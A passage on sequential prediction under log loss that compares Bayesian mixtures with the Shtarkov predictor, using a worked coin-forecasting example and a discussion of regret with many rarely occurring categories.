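The Bayesian competitors in the two recent studies are Gaussian and Dirichlet process methods. Neither study includes a mixture of the normal experts or reports log losses, so neither directly compares a mixture with the Shtarkov predictor for the same family on real data under log loss, which both methods use.

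For some families of experts, the result can be calculated almost entirely before any test on data. Suppose a record of 10,000 days has rain on 3,000 of them, and the experts are all coins. The best coin loses about 6,109 nats. If the forecaster knows the horizon, the Shtarkov predictor loses 4.84 nats more than the best coin, the Jeffreys mixture 4.83 and the uniform mixture 4.47. Any real record of the same length with the same number of rainy days would give the same totals, whatever their order. For normal experts with known variance, conditional NML and the mixture with equal weights make identical forecasts after the first outcome, so a test could not separate them.

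A researcher could follow the coin predictors from day to day using the weighted sum of experts that Barron and colleagues derived to speed up the Shtarkov predictor's forecasts. Outcomes with many categories, most of which rarely occur, would provide a more informative test. If only one of 50 categories ever appears, the Jeffreys mixture's regret exceeds the minimax value by an amount that approaches 17 nats as the record grows, compared with 0.35 nats for two categories. Such differences might appear in sales records with many rarely bought products.
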